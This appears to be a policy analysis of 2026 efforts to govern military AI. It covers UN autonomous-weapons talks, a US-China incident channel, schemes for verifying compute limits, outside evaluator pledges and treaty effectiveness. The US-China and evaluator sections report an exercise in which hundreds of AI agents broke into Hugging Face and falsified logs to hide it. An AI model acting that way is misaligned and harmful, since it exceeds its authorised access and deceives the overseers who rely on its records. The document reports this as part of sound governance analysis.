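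The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. The experts are to recommend its legal nature, and one option is a binding protocol to the convention, Anews reports. The conference's Swiss president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

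The new mandate goes somewhat further than the old one. From 2023 to 2026 the experts worked on the elements of an instrument, and now they are to work on the instrument itself, with a deadline. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding text by the end of 2026. The instrument could also be another political declaration, and any party can still block it.

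Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on risks from AI, said that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year while the weapons enable atrocities. His complaint suggests that the talks themselves are a more plausible substitute for a treaty than confidence-building measures are. A government that does not want binding rules can renew a mandate every two or three years, point to progress on the text and avoid refusing outright. Russia, for example, has praised the convention as the best possible platform, and in September it asked that the expert group "remain a forum for discussions". The test will come in 2028, when the parties have to decide what kind of instrument they have written.

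### Leaving the consensus forum

Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that states should move the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. It says that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block talks on a binding instrument. Officials from 96 countries attended the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, in New York in May 2025. The Assembly would also include dozens of states outside the convention, which has 128 parties.

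Votes in the UN General Assembly show wide support for action on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on them by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States had joined the opponents. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a further resolution. Anews reports that, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, 163 states had by doing so called for negotiating an instrument.

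These figures overstate how many governments would join a treaty. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so voting for one does not bind a state. Campaigners counted 76 states willing to start negotiating on the September text, fewer than half the number that voted in favour of the resolutions.

Supporters of a treaty could also meet outside the UN, as Norway and its partners did for cluster munitions. The main objection to both routes is that the leading military powers would stay away. Russia says that discussing the matter outside the convention would be counterproductive, and Britain regards the convention as uniquely suited to the task. But negotiating within the convention would not guarantee these powers' participation either, because a protocol binds only the parties that accept it. The consensus rule lets Russia or the United States weaken a text that it may then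 decline to join. Smaller states have to judge whether a weaker text would persuade these powers to accept it. The American record on mines gives only modest grounds for hope, since the United States accepted the convention's revised rules but never joined the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines.

States that left would also have less chance to influence what the largest armed forces do with autonomous weapons in the meantime. These weapons are new and improving, unlike the old, cheap mines that a treaty stigmatised. A treaty among states that do not make autonomous weapons might restrain buyers more than it restrains producers.

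### Washington and Beijing

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular bilateral dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The American text uses Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", while the Chinese text refers to AI and gives the date as "in November". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

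The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963, but the leaders who used the hotline commanded the forces they were discussing. Private companies run most advanced AI systems, so a government may not know that there is anything to report. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise earlier in 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have suspected an American attack before anyone in Washington could explain what had happened.

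Several experts told VOA what a working channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, said each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to the job. He expected one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

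A country that reports an accident also reveals to its rival what the system can do and how its safeguards failed. Trump said after the summit that he did not want to "open it up" to China while the United States was ahead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow, but he still saw the dialogue as a useful confidence-building measure. The two governments will probably use the channel almost entirely for accidents that the other side has already noticed. Those messages could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

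It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) equates the promised exchange with the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, which took place on 19 November. If that reading is correct, the two governments have yet to hold a technical session in which officials could settle thresholds and procedures.

The agreement on human involvement in military decisions came out of that meeting and is publicly known mainly from an American television interview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The Straits Times quoted a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military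 Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account describes a proposal by one leader and does not mention military operations.

Bessent's two versions would have very different effects. The first, which requires humans to take part in every military decision, would prohibit drones that pick their own targets. The second requires a human only in launching a major operation, so an officer could release a thousand such drones and still comply. It would permit most of the weapons under discussion in Geneva, and generals are unlikely to resist it, since few of them want a machine to start a war without them.

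The Shenzhen agreement is much broader than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker pledge. Both governments published the same commitment in 2024, so each could cite the other's words. In 2026 a Chinese official could deny Bessent's account without contradicting anything Beijing has put in writing. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. A joint sentence stating which decisions need a human, and at what point, would be a small step, but other governments would at least know what had been promised.

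## What could be verified in a limit on AI

A rule that humans must take part in military decisions, like the one Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, would be hard to verify because it governs software and the conduct of soldiers. Inspectors can see very little of either, and a software update can change how a weapon behaves overnight. A limit on training large AI models would give inspectors more to check, because training requires computer chips, buildings to house them and electricity, all of which leave physical traces.

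### Evidence that a human decided

Arms inspectors usually verify compliance by measuring something. Under the INF treaty, they could tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s by the neutrons their warheads gave off, and any trained expert could check the result. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to reach conclusions all experts would accept.

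A weapon that chooses its own targets may also look just like one that does not. Inspectors could ask to read its code, but Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state could update the software after the inspection, which is much quicker than building another missile.

A government that wanted to show it was keeping humans in control could hand over its test records. These might show that a system waited for an operator's approval in every trial, but the government would have chosen the trials, and a rival could not tell whether the version in the field was the one tested. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, 2020) outlines a possible standard process for certifying military AI, which would at least make such records easier to compare.

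Legal reviews of new weapons are another possible source of evidence. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to carry them out. A review shows that government lawyers approved a design on certain assumptions about its use, but not how soldiers later used the weapon. The protocol also gives other states no right to read the reviews.

After an incident, a log could show who approved a strike and when. If an officer approved 90 targets in 90 minutes, the log would show that a human approved each one, but not whether the officer weighed the evidence. The state that owns the log could also edit it or refuse to release it.

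Foreign officers could watch an exercise and see operators approve each target. However, the host would choose the weapons' operating mode, and its forces might switch to another in wartime, when jamming could cut the radio link to the operator. All this evidence comes from the observed state, so it would work better as confidence-building than as verification. It could help two governments that both want to explain an accident, but it would do little to reassure a government that suspected the other of lying.

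Lamberth and Scharre suggest either fitting weapons with devices that alert inspectors to any change in software, or having the manufacturer fix the permitted code in hardware. But an army might improve its software for innocent reasons just before a conflict, and the alert would look like proof of cheating. States could instead limit something visible, for example by banning all small armed drones, however they choose targets. Cold War missile treaties did this when they covered whole classes of missile regardless of warhead. But a ban on all small armed drones would include those that people fly, which armies are unlikely to accept.

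### Binding rules without inspectors

States could still make human control a legal duty. Much of the law of war binds states without inspections. For example, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and Lamberth and Scharre consider it successful so far. They argue that reciprocity matters more than legal status, because armies hold back mostly for fear that the enemy will respond in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

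Reciprocity only works if the other side notices a violation. A soldier's eye injuries can show that a blinding laser was used, but a death in a drone strike looks the same whether a person or a program selected the target. Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans hold up better in wartime than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, and that rules are fragile if armies can break them by accident. Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. A software fault could undermine a rule on human control in much the same way.

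A rival could not observe a violation of a binding rule on AI in either drones or nuclear weapons, so the rule would mainly help armies that already want to follow it, by giving their lawyers and engineers a standard to work to. This is more reassuring for nuclear weapons than for drones, because governments have strong reasons of their own to keep software from launching a nuclear attack.

### Finding and counting the chips

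Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for a recent chip, reaching the threshold takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

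A data centre with 30,000 such chips would need about 96 days. Hiding that many chips and their power supply would be difficult but not impossible.

States could begin by declaring their data centres and how many chips each one holds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. This needs no new technology. To find undeclared chips, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, which they think is more reliable than searching for secret data centres because the supply chain is narrow. Smuggling would weaken the system. A rival could also learn from the declarations how much computing power a state could mobilise in a crisis, and where it was.

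Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, using a secret key to prove its identity. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 300 kilometres away. This could reveal only the chip's general location, so it is less intrusive than a visit. But anyone who extracted the key could use another machine to answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think the method would probably need chips with better protection against tampering.

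Once verifiers have found the chips, they still need to check what the chips are being used for. Operators could keep a register of the work each chip has done, and verifiers could confirm parts of it by rerunning that work. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting ("compute" means processing power). The verifiers would need a data centre that both sides trusted, because the work they reran could include a company's code and training data. Power readings would reveal less of this information but are harder to interpret, especially if the operator is trying to deceive the verifiers.

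Suppose verifiers can account for nine-tenths of the work done by 30,000 chips over 96 days. The remaining 290,000 chip-days are only a tenth of what a threshold run needs, but ten sites with the same gap could carry out a whole run if they linked their chips. Developers are getting better at training models across several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

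They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group and only a slow link to the outside. The group could then run a model that answers questions in text, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to any code, and the method would require only minor changes to existing technology. It would suit sites that a state had agreed not to use for training.

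### The six-layer scheme

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, combines such methods into six layers. The layers are meant to check that declared work was what the operator claimed, that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that nobody has hidden a large stock of chips.

| Layer | How it would work | What is ready | What it might reveal beyond compliance |
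|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but rivals could not yet trust them | Models, data and code, if the protection failed |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Taps, analysis software and trusted computers all need development | Much the same, since the traffic carries the work itself |
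| Sensors | Power meters estimate total activity, and verifiers repeat some of the declared work | Researchers still need better estimates and tamper-proof casings | How busy a site is and when, plus any code that verifiers run again |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon | Whatever else the staff know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Who the key people are and how they work |
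| National intelligence | Each state uses spies and intercepted communications | Already in use | Anything the spies can find |

The three methods that rely on people have precedents, but nobody knows how well they would work if a government chose loyal staff and told them to lie. The technical methods could give firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade them until research makes substantial progress. Baker and colleagues also want safeguards on any monitoring equipment that could shut chips down, such as a rule that several parties must approve its use.

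Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and how much is gained by combining them depends on whether that is true. If three layers each had a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. If one weakness could defeat all three, the chance would still be 30 per cent. The true figure would probably lie between these, because the technical layers all need equipment that both sides trust, and whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on what the same employees are willing to say.

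### An American–Chinese duty to declare

Daley tests these ideas on an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covered, and would prohibit undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size. Each side would have warning of the other's progress, which would reduce the risk of a surprise, but the agreement would not limit how capable a model could become.

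National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computer clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request managed access if they did not match. The two governments would also decide beforehand which breaches were serious and what consequences they would have.

Suppose a Chinese company has 60,000 chips at one site and declares no large training run. It reports that half the chips serve customers and the other half run many small experiments. By the earlier figures, the 30,000 chips reported as running experiments could complete a threshold run in about 96 days, so the secretariat must find out whether they were working together. It might ask how they are connected, how heavily the company used them and how much data passed between them. As Daley points out,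 such information could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its training.

The secretariat would also have to work fast. If it received records every three months, the company could finish most of the run before anyone had grounds to ask about it. Daley writes that once someone has trained and copied a model, detection still provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants checks during training, a quick procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in steps.

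Daley also argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Software that can detect a forbidden run from limited data can also reveal other information from the same data. Successive summary reports might show how often a company starts new experiments, and records of failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these reports and records with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until it had better software. A government that foresees this will supply less data, which restarts the cycle of doubt and demands for more access.

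Better satellites helped make the missile limits of 1972 possible, and neither superpower could stop the other's satellites from passing overhead. Chip records are different because a government can refuse to hand them over. A rival can study power use and job advertisements without any agreement, so a short report on compliance might add little to what it already knows. Nobody has yet measured how much a whole monitoring system would reveal.

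Daley's remedy is monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the other side collected and kept. American and Russian inspectors did something similar under New START when they counted covered warheads. Daley cites research that reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state.

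He also assumes that both governments want the warning. A government that expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly would have little reason to declare its progress. Trump's reluctance to open up to China while the United States is ahead suggests this assumption may be wrong.

### Can inspection replace missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They accept that most of the methods they describe need years of research, but argue that more access can often make up for the missing technology. For example, chips cannot yet reliably report their own location, but inspectors can already count them. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they wanted one strongly enough.

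This is convincing for finding chips but less so for establishing what they did. An inspector cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them, and has to examine records or code, which may be secret. Inspection can therefore replace some of the technology, but it makes the transparency–security trade-off worse. Governments might accept that if they became frightened enough of AI, as Soviet leaders did when they overruled their generals on inspections in 1986.

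### More capability from the same compute

Even a perfectly verified limit on training compute might not restrain what models can do. Lamberth and Scharre report that between 2012 and 2021 the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every nine months. If large models improved at the same rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a sixteenth as many in three years. The data centre with 30,000 chips could then produce it in six days, using far less compute than the threshold. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor more and more companies.

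Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it use more compute on each answer, without training a new one. Illinois counts later fine-tuning and other modifications towards its threshold, but not the compute a model uses to answer. Copies are another problem, because running a trained model takes much less compute than training it. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto the internet despite the company's efforts to control access. Daley therefore treats a large training run as a useful warning sign for now rather than a permanent measure of capability.

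States could require safety tests as well as limits on training. Verifiers would then have to confirm that the tested model was the one the company later used. Some chips can already run agreed code in a protected area without showing either side the other's secrets, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They add that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, so even a genuine test result might be weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

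### What the companies have promised

AI companies hold most of the information a verifier would need, and some have begun letting outsiders see it. Their earlier pledges were more about restraint. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It could do this without anyone's consent, as a government can when it ends a moratorium.

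In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators much the same access as its employees have, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for them to use external auditors and have a board committee oversee the results, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes it as voluntary and non-binding.

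Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. It would instead show the withheld information to evaluators and let them report their conclusions. Governments have used international inspectors for a similar purpose.

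Access during development matters because tests of a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI's models arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do such testing itself, but the point about timing is sound. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings.

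OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says they have less access than Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

The companies and evaluators have also argued over what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control, according to people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and one proposal was for company staff to watch evaluators at work. Anthropic said this did not describe all its talks. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved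 the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it would redact only confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

Companies can also choose evaluators they do other business with. Anthropic's first evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company that already had a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

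Illinois had already gone further, becoming in July 2026 the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to companies that train models above the 10²⁶ threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but a company may require them to read these on its premises and may restrict their notes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

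Under the law passed by the Illinois General Assembly, auditors will check mainly whether each developer follows a safety framework that it wrote itself. The law does not limit how much compute a company may use. It makes part of a voluntary pledge binding, but only until the company withdraws the pledge. A company that had promised in its framework to pause could not legally ignore the promise while it remained there, but could remove it as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

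Leading companies were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily before Illinois required it. The promises of September 2026 came too late to have influenced the law. The law gives no foreign government a right to information, so a Chinese official checking whether an American company was keeping its promises would have to rely on an auditor the company had chosen and a report it had redacted.

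## The cases compared, with the statistical evidence

None of the pledges on military artificial intelligence (AI) gives one government a right to check another's conduct. Several of the arms control cases also began with pledges that nobody could check, but governments later agreed to inspections. The American and Russian arsenals have two rows in the table because the two governments inspected each other's missiles but never each other's short-range nuclear weapons.

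| Case | What states pledged | What others could see | Who could refuse access | What became binding | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional forces in Europe | Notice of large exercises | Exercises, then bases and weapons | Hosts until 1986, then nobody within the quota | The CFE treaty of 1990 | Russia stopped inspections in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| Nuclear testing | Moratoriums | Seismic and other signals from afar | Hosts, except under the threshold treaties from 1990 | Partial bans and limits, but not the complete ban | No announced test since 2017 |
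| American and Russian missiles | To keep to limits when no treaty was in force | Launchers by satellite, missiles and warheads through inspection | Nobody under the inspected treaties | SALT I, INF, START I and New START | All had ended by February 2026 |
| Short-range nuclear weapons | Parallel cuts in 1991–92 | Very little | Both sides | Nothing | The cuts apparently lasted |
| Argentina and Brazil | Peaceful use only | Guided tours, then all nuclear material | Both, until they agreed to joint inspections | Two agreements of 1991 | Still in force |
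| Biological weapons | American renunciation in 1969 | Voluntary annual returns | Every state | A ban without inspectors | In force, despite a huge Soviet violation |
| Chemical weapons | American and Soviet data exchanges and visits | Declared stocks and plants | Nobody, though hosts can restrict access | A ban with inspectors | In force, with serious violations |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Moratoriums and a promise to negotiate | Compulsory reports and evidence from the field | Most states in practice, as members have never sent a mission | Two bans | Mostly, until withdrawals began in 2025 |
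| Military AI | Human responsibility or control | What each government publishes | Every state | Nothing so far | Too early to tell |

Agreements often had inspections or legal force, but not both. States made the bans on biological weapons, landmines and cluster munitions binding without routine inspections, while European armies accepted inspectors for decades under documents that were not treaties. The right to inspect did not make restraint permanent. Argentina, Brazil and most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention still admit inspectors, but Russia shut them out under both the CFE treaty and New START.

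### Steps towards a treaty

In Europe, each new agreement up to 1990 added access that host states could not refuse, and the last of them was a treaty. The other cases fit this pattern less closely. Argentina and Brazil could decline every visit until shortly before they signed a treaty. Seismologists spent two decades exchanging data that any government could withhold, yet diplomats adopted their design for the test ban's monitoring network. By contrast, states participating in the Vienna Document have had to accept inspections since 1990 but have never turned it into a treaty.

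Practice explains these cases better than the loss of a right to refuse. Army officers, nuclear scientists and chemical companies had all practised the procedures before negotiators wrote the rules, whereas nobody gained similar experience from the annual returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. Argentina and Brazil fit less well, because their presidents' guided tours of nuclear facilities gave no practice in accounting for uranium, though their officials did get used to working together. Practice also does not make governments want a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had the longest technical preparation of any of these agreements and is still not in force.

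Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, studied the same question in a larger sample of agreements proposed since 1945. She examined how the three dimensions of legalisation (obligation, precision and delegation) influence whether an agreement enters into force. Governments that fear cheating want a more legalised agreement, but they also risk being tied to one that no longer suits them. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, reports that Kreps's data cover 48 agreements, 29 of which entered into force, and that her results show an agreement is more likely to become binding if it builds on an earlier one.

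That supports the idea that small steps help, but it has other possible explanations. Governments that have signed one agreement may sign another because they are still on good terms. They may also return to subjects they found easy to agree on the first time.

The fourth pattern, that confidence-building measures (CBMs) without follow-up stay voluntary, is nearly true by definition. We can test it only if "follow-up" means something other than a treaty, such as analysing the information, asking about gaps and improving the next round. The seismologists did this after each trial, and the members of the biological convention did not. But better analysis of the biological returns might not have settled the disputes that defeated the protocol.

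The summit texts on military AI fit the pattern too, since nobody reviews what governments have done to carry them out. They are also very recent. The first AI summit was in 2023, and European states took eleven years to get from the Final Act to the Stockholm Document.

### Weapons that others can see

The evidence is strongest for the claim that states can limit large, visible weapons without inspectors. They did so with warships in the 1920s, atmospheric tests in 1963 and missile launchers in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe found the same tendency when they classified 24 weapon technologies. Their sample includes technologies on which states never reached an agreement, so they could compare successes with failures. They claim only that technology makes some agreements harder to design, not that it decides the outcome.

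Remote monitoring was enough to reach these agreements, but the launcher limits were not very effective and the naval limits did not last. Visibility also depends on more than size. A tank is easy to photograph, but the CFE treaty covered tens of thousands that could be moved or kept in sheds, and its parties wanted inspectors.

### Bans on weapons that states can spare

Members complied best with bans that lacked inspections when they had little use for the weapon, as with mines and cluster munitions, and worst when they expected it to be very useful, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

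Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reach a similar conclusion from a much longer history, spanning ancient prohibitions on poison to the cluster munitions convention. They argue that success depends on whether states want a restraint (desirability) and whether they can make it work (feasibility). States weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", meaning the suffering it causes, the danger to civilians or the threat to political stability. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies can follow it, whether others can check compliance, and how many states have to agree.

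| Condition | Where it helped | Where its absence hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Military value is low compared with horribleness | Armies gave up lasers that blind permanently but kept ones that dazzle | States with nuclear weapons value them too highly to give them up |
| The rule is clear | A complete ban on blinding lasers | A ban of 1899 covered gas in projectiles, so Germany released it from canisters in the First World War |
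| Armies can follow the rule | A ban on a weapon they do not need | Submarines that surfaced to warn merchant crews became easy targets |
| Others can check | Large warships | Software that a government can change after an inspection |
| Few states have to agree | American and Soviet missile treaties | AI, which many countries can develop |

The historical record supports military value as the most important condition, and Scharre and Lamberth note that Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof had reached much the same view. Other conditions also matter. Gas is militarily useful because even the threat of it forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which makes it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Yet most armies have refrained from using gas, partly because they fear retaliation.

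Horribleness is much harder to measure in advance. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it is unclear why people consider death by poison worse than many other deaths in war. Earlier rules seem to matter, since a ban on one weapon makes a ban on a similar one easier, but a government cannot know from this which new weapon will provoke the same revulsion. Scharre and Lamberth also drew their criteria from the same cases they were explaining, so the criteria are more useful as a checklist than for prediction.

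Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has "little to no bearing on its success". They point to treaties that states broke in wartime and to informal arrangements that held, such as the Australia Group's controls on chemical and biological exports. That comparison is not quite fair to treaties, because asking an army to give up a weapon during a war is much harder than asking friendly governments to coordinate export licences in peacetime. States may also choose informal arrangements where they expect the least trouble.

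### Counting treaties

Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent, or about 50, had no oversight. Under the others, states either accepted verification by an independent body, reported on themselves without anyone checking, or could only raise concerns with one another. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

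These figures are descriptive counts from a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, which brought together about 60 professionals, researchers and students. They do not come from a peer-reviewed study of causes. Some of the categories are also doubtful. Wan and colleagues list the SALT, INF and START agreements as examples of independent inspection, but SALT relied on satellites, and under the other two, American and Soviet officers inspected each other. Wan and colleagues also describe the 40 per cent of agreements as 40 per cent of "all regulated weapons", although an agreement may cover anything from a single border zone to a whole class of missile.

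The totals depend heavily on what counts as arms control. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, including terms that victors imposed on defeated enemies. If her list contained all 128 Uppsala agreements, the share without oversight could be anywhere from 23 to 66 per cent, depending on the other 97. The clustering in the 1990s is probably more reliable than the overall percentage, because it fits what we know of that decade's chemical, nuclear and European treaties.

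In her master's thesis, Budlong examined which features help agreements last. She took the 29 agreements in Kreps's data that had entered into force and used qualitative comparative analysis, a method of marking each feature as present or absent and finding combinations that go with a given result. Long-lived agreements included at least one nuclear-armed state and did not provide for technology transfers. Surprisingly, the absence of verification was one of the conditions sufficient for a long life, though not a necessary one. Budlong suggests there may be an ideal level of verification.

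A simpler explanation is that states verify the agreements they find hardest to keep. START I and New START limited weapons that both sides valued, and both treaties had expiry dates. The ban on nuclear weapons on the seabed has no inspectors and no expiry date, but few governments wanted to put weapons there. How long a treaty lasts is also a poor measure of restraint, since the biological convention remained in force the whole time the Soviet Union was violating it. The method leaves out changes in politics and technology, as Budlong acknowledges, and it treats a satellite clause and a full inspection system as the same.

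Similar treaties can have different purposes, which further limits what counting them can show. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes three aims that states pursue through agreements, namely disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival, and argues that the Nixon administration combined all three in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A government that signed mainly for advantage may leave once the advantage is gone, even if inspectors have found no cheating.

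### Do treaties restrain states or sort them?

States choose which treaties to join, so members can behave better than outsiders even if the treaty has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 80 do not want a certain weapon and 20 do. A ban attracts 72 of the first group and 4 of the second. If it changes nobody's conduct, 4 of the 76 members will build the weapon, or about 5 per cent, compared with 16 of the 24 outsiders, or 67 per cent.

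The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the most closely studied example. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 13 statistical studies. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Researchers have few cases, and governments hide when their weapons programmes began and ended, so recoding one or two countries can change a result.

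In the peer-reviewed article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with the sorting problem. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year, then compared members with non-members that looked similar on that and other measures. CSIS reports that they put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If those rates held for ten years, about 50 per cent of the non-members would start a programme, against about 11 per cent of the members. Rates that high can only describe countries at high risk of seeking the bomb, not the average country.

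This is the best statistical evidence that an arms control treaty changes conduct. Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated that any factor they had missed would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS nevertheless says the question may be unanswerable, because the most important factor is how much a government wants the bomb, and governments have good reason to hide that.

Research on another kind of treaty shows how much such a factor can matter. Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* studied states that had accepted Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which bars them from restricting certain foreign payments. Using a statistical method that allows for unobserved reasons for joining, she found that the legal commitment did little to constrain states independently of the conditions that led them to sign. Payment restrictions carry no risk of surprise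 attack, so the result may not apply to weapons, but it is a good reason to be cautious about comparisons that leave those conditions out.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway, and that agreements requiring larger changes need stronger enforcement. The same reasoning applies to inspection, since a government that has already decided to give up a weapon loses less by admitting inspectors.

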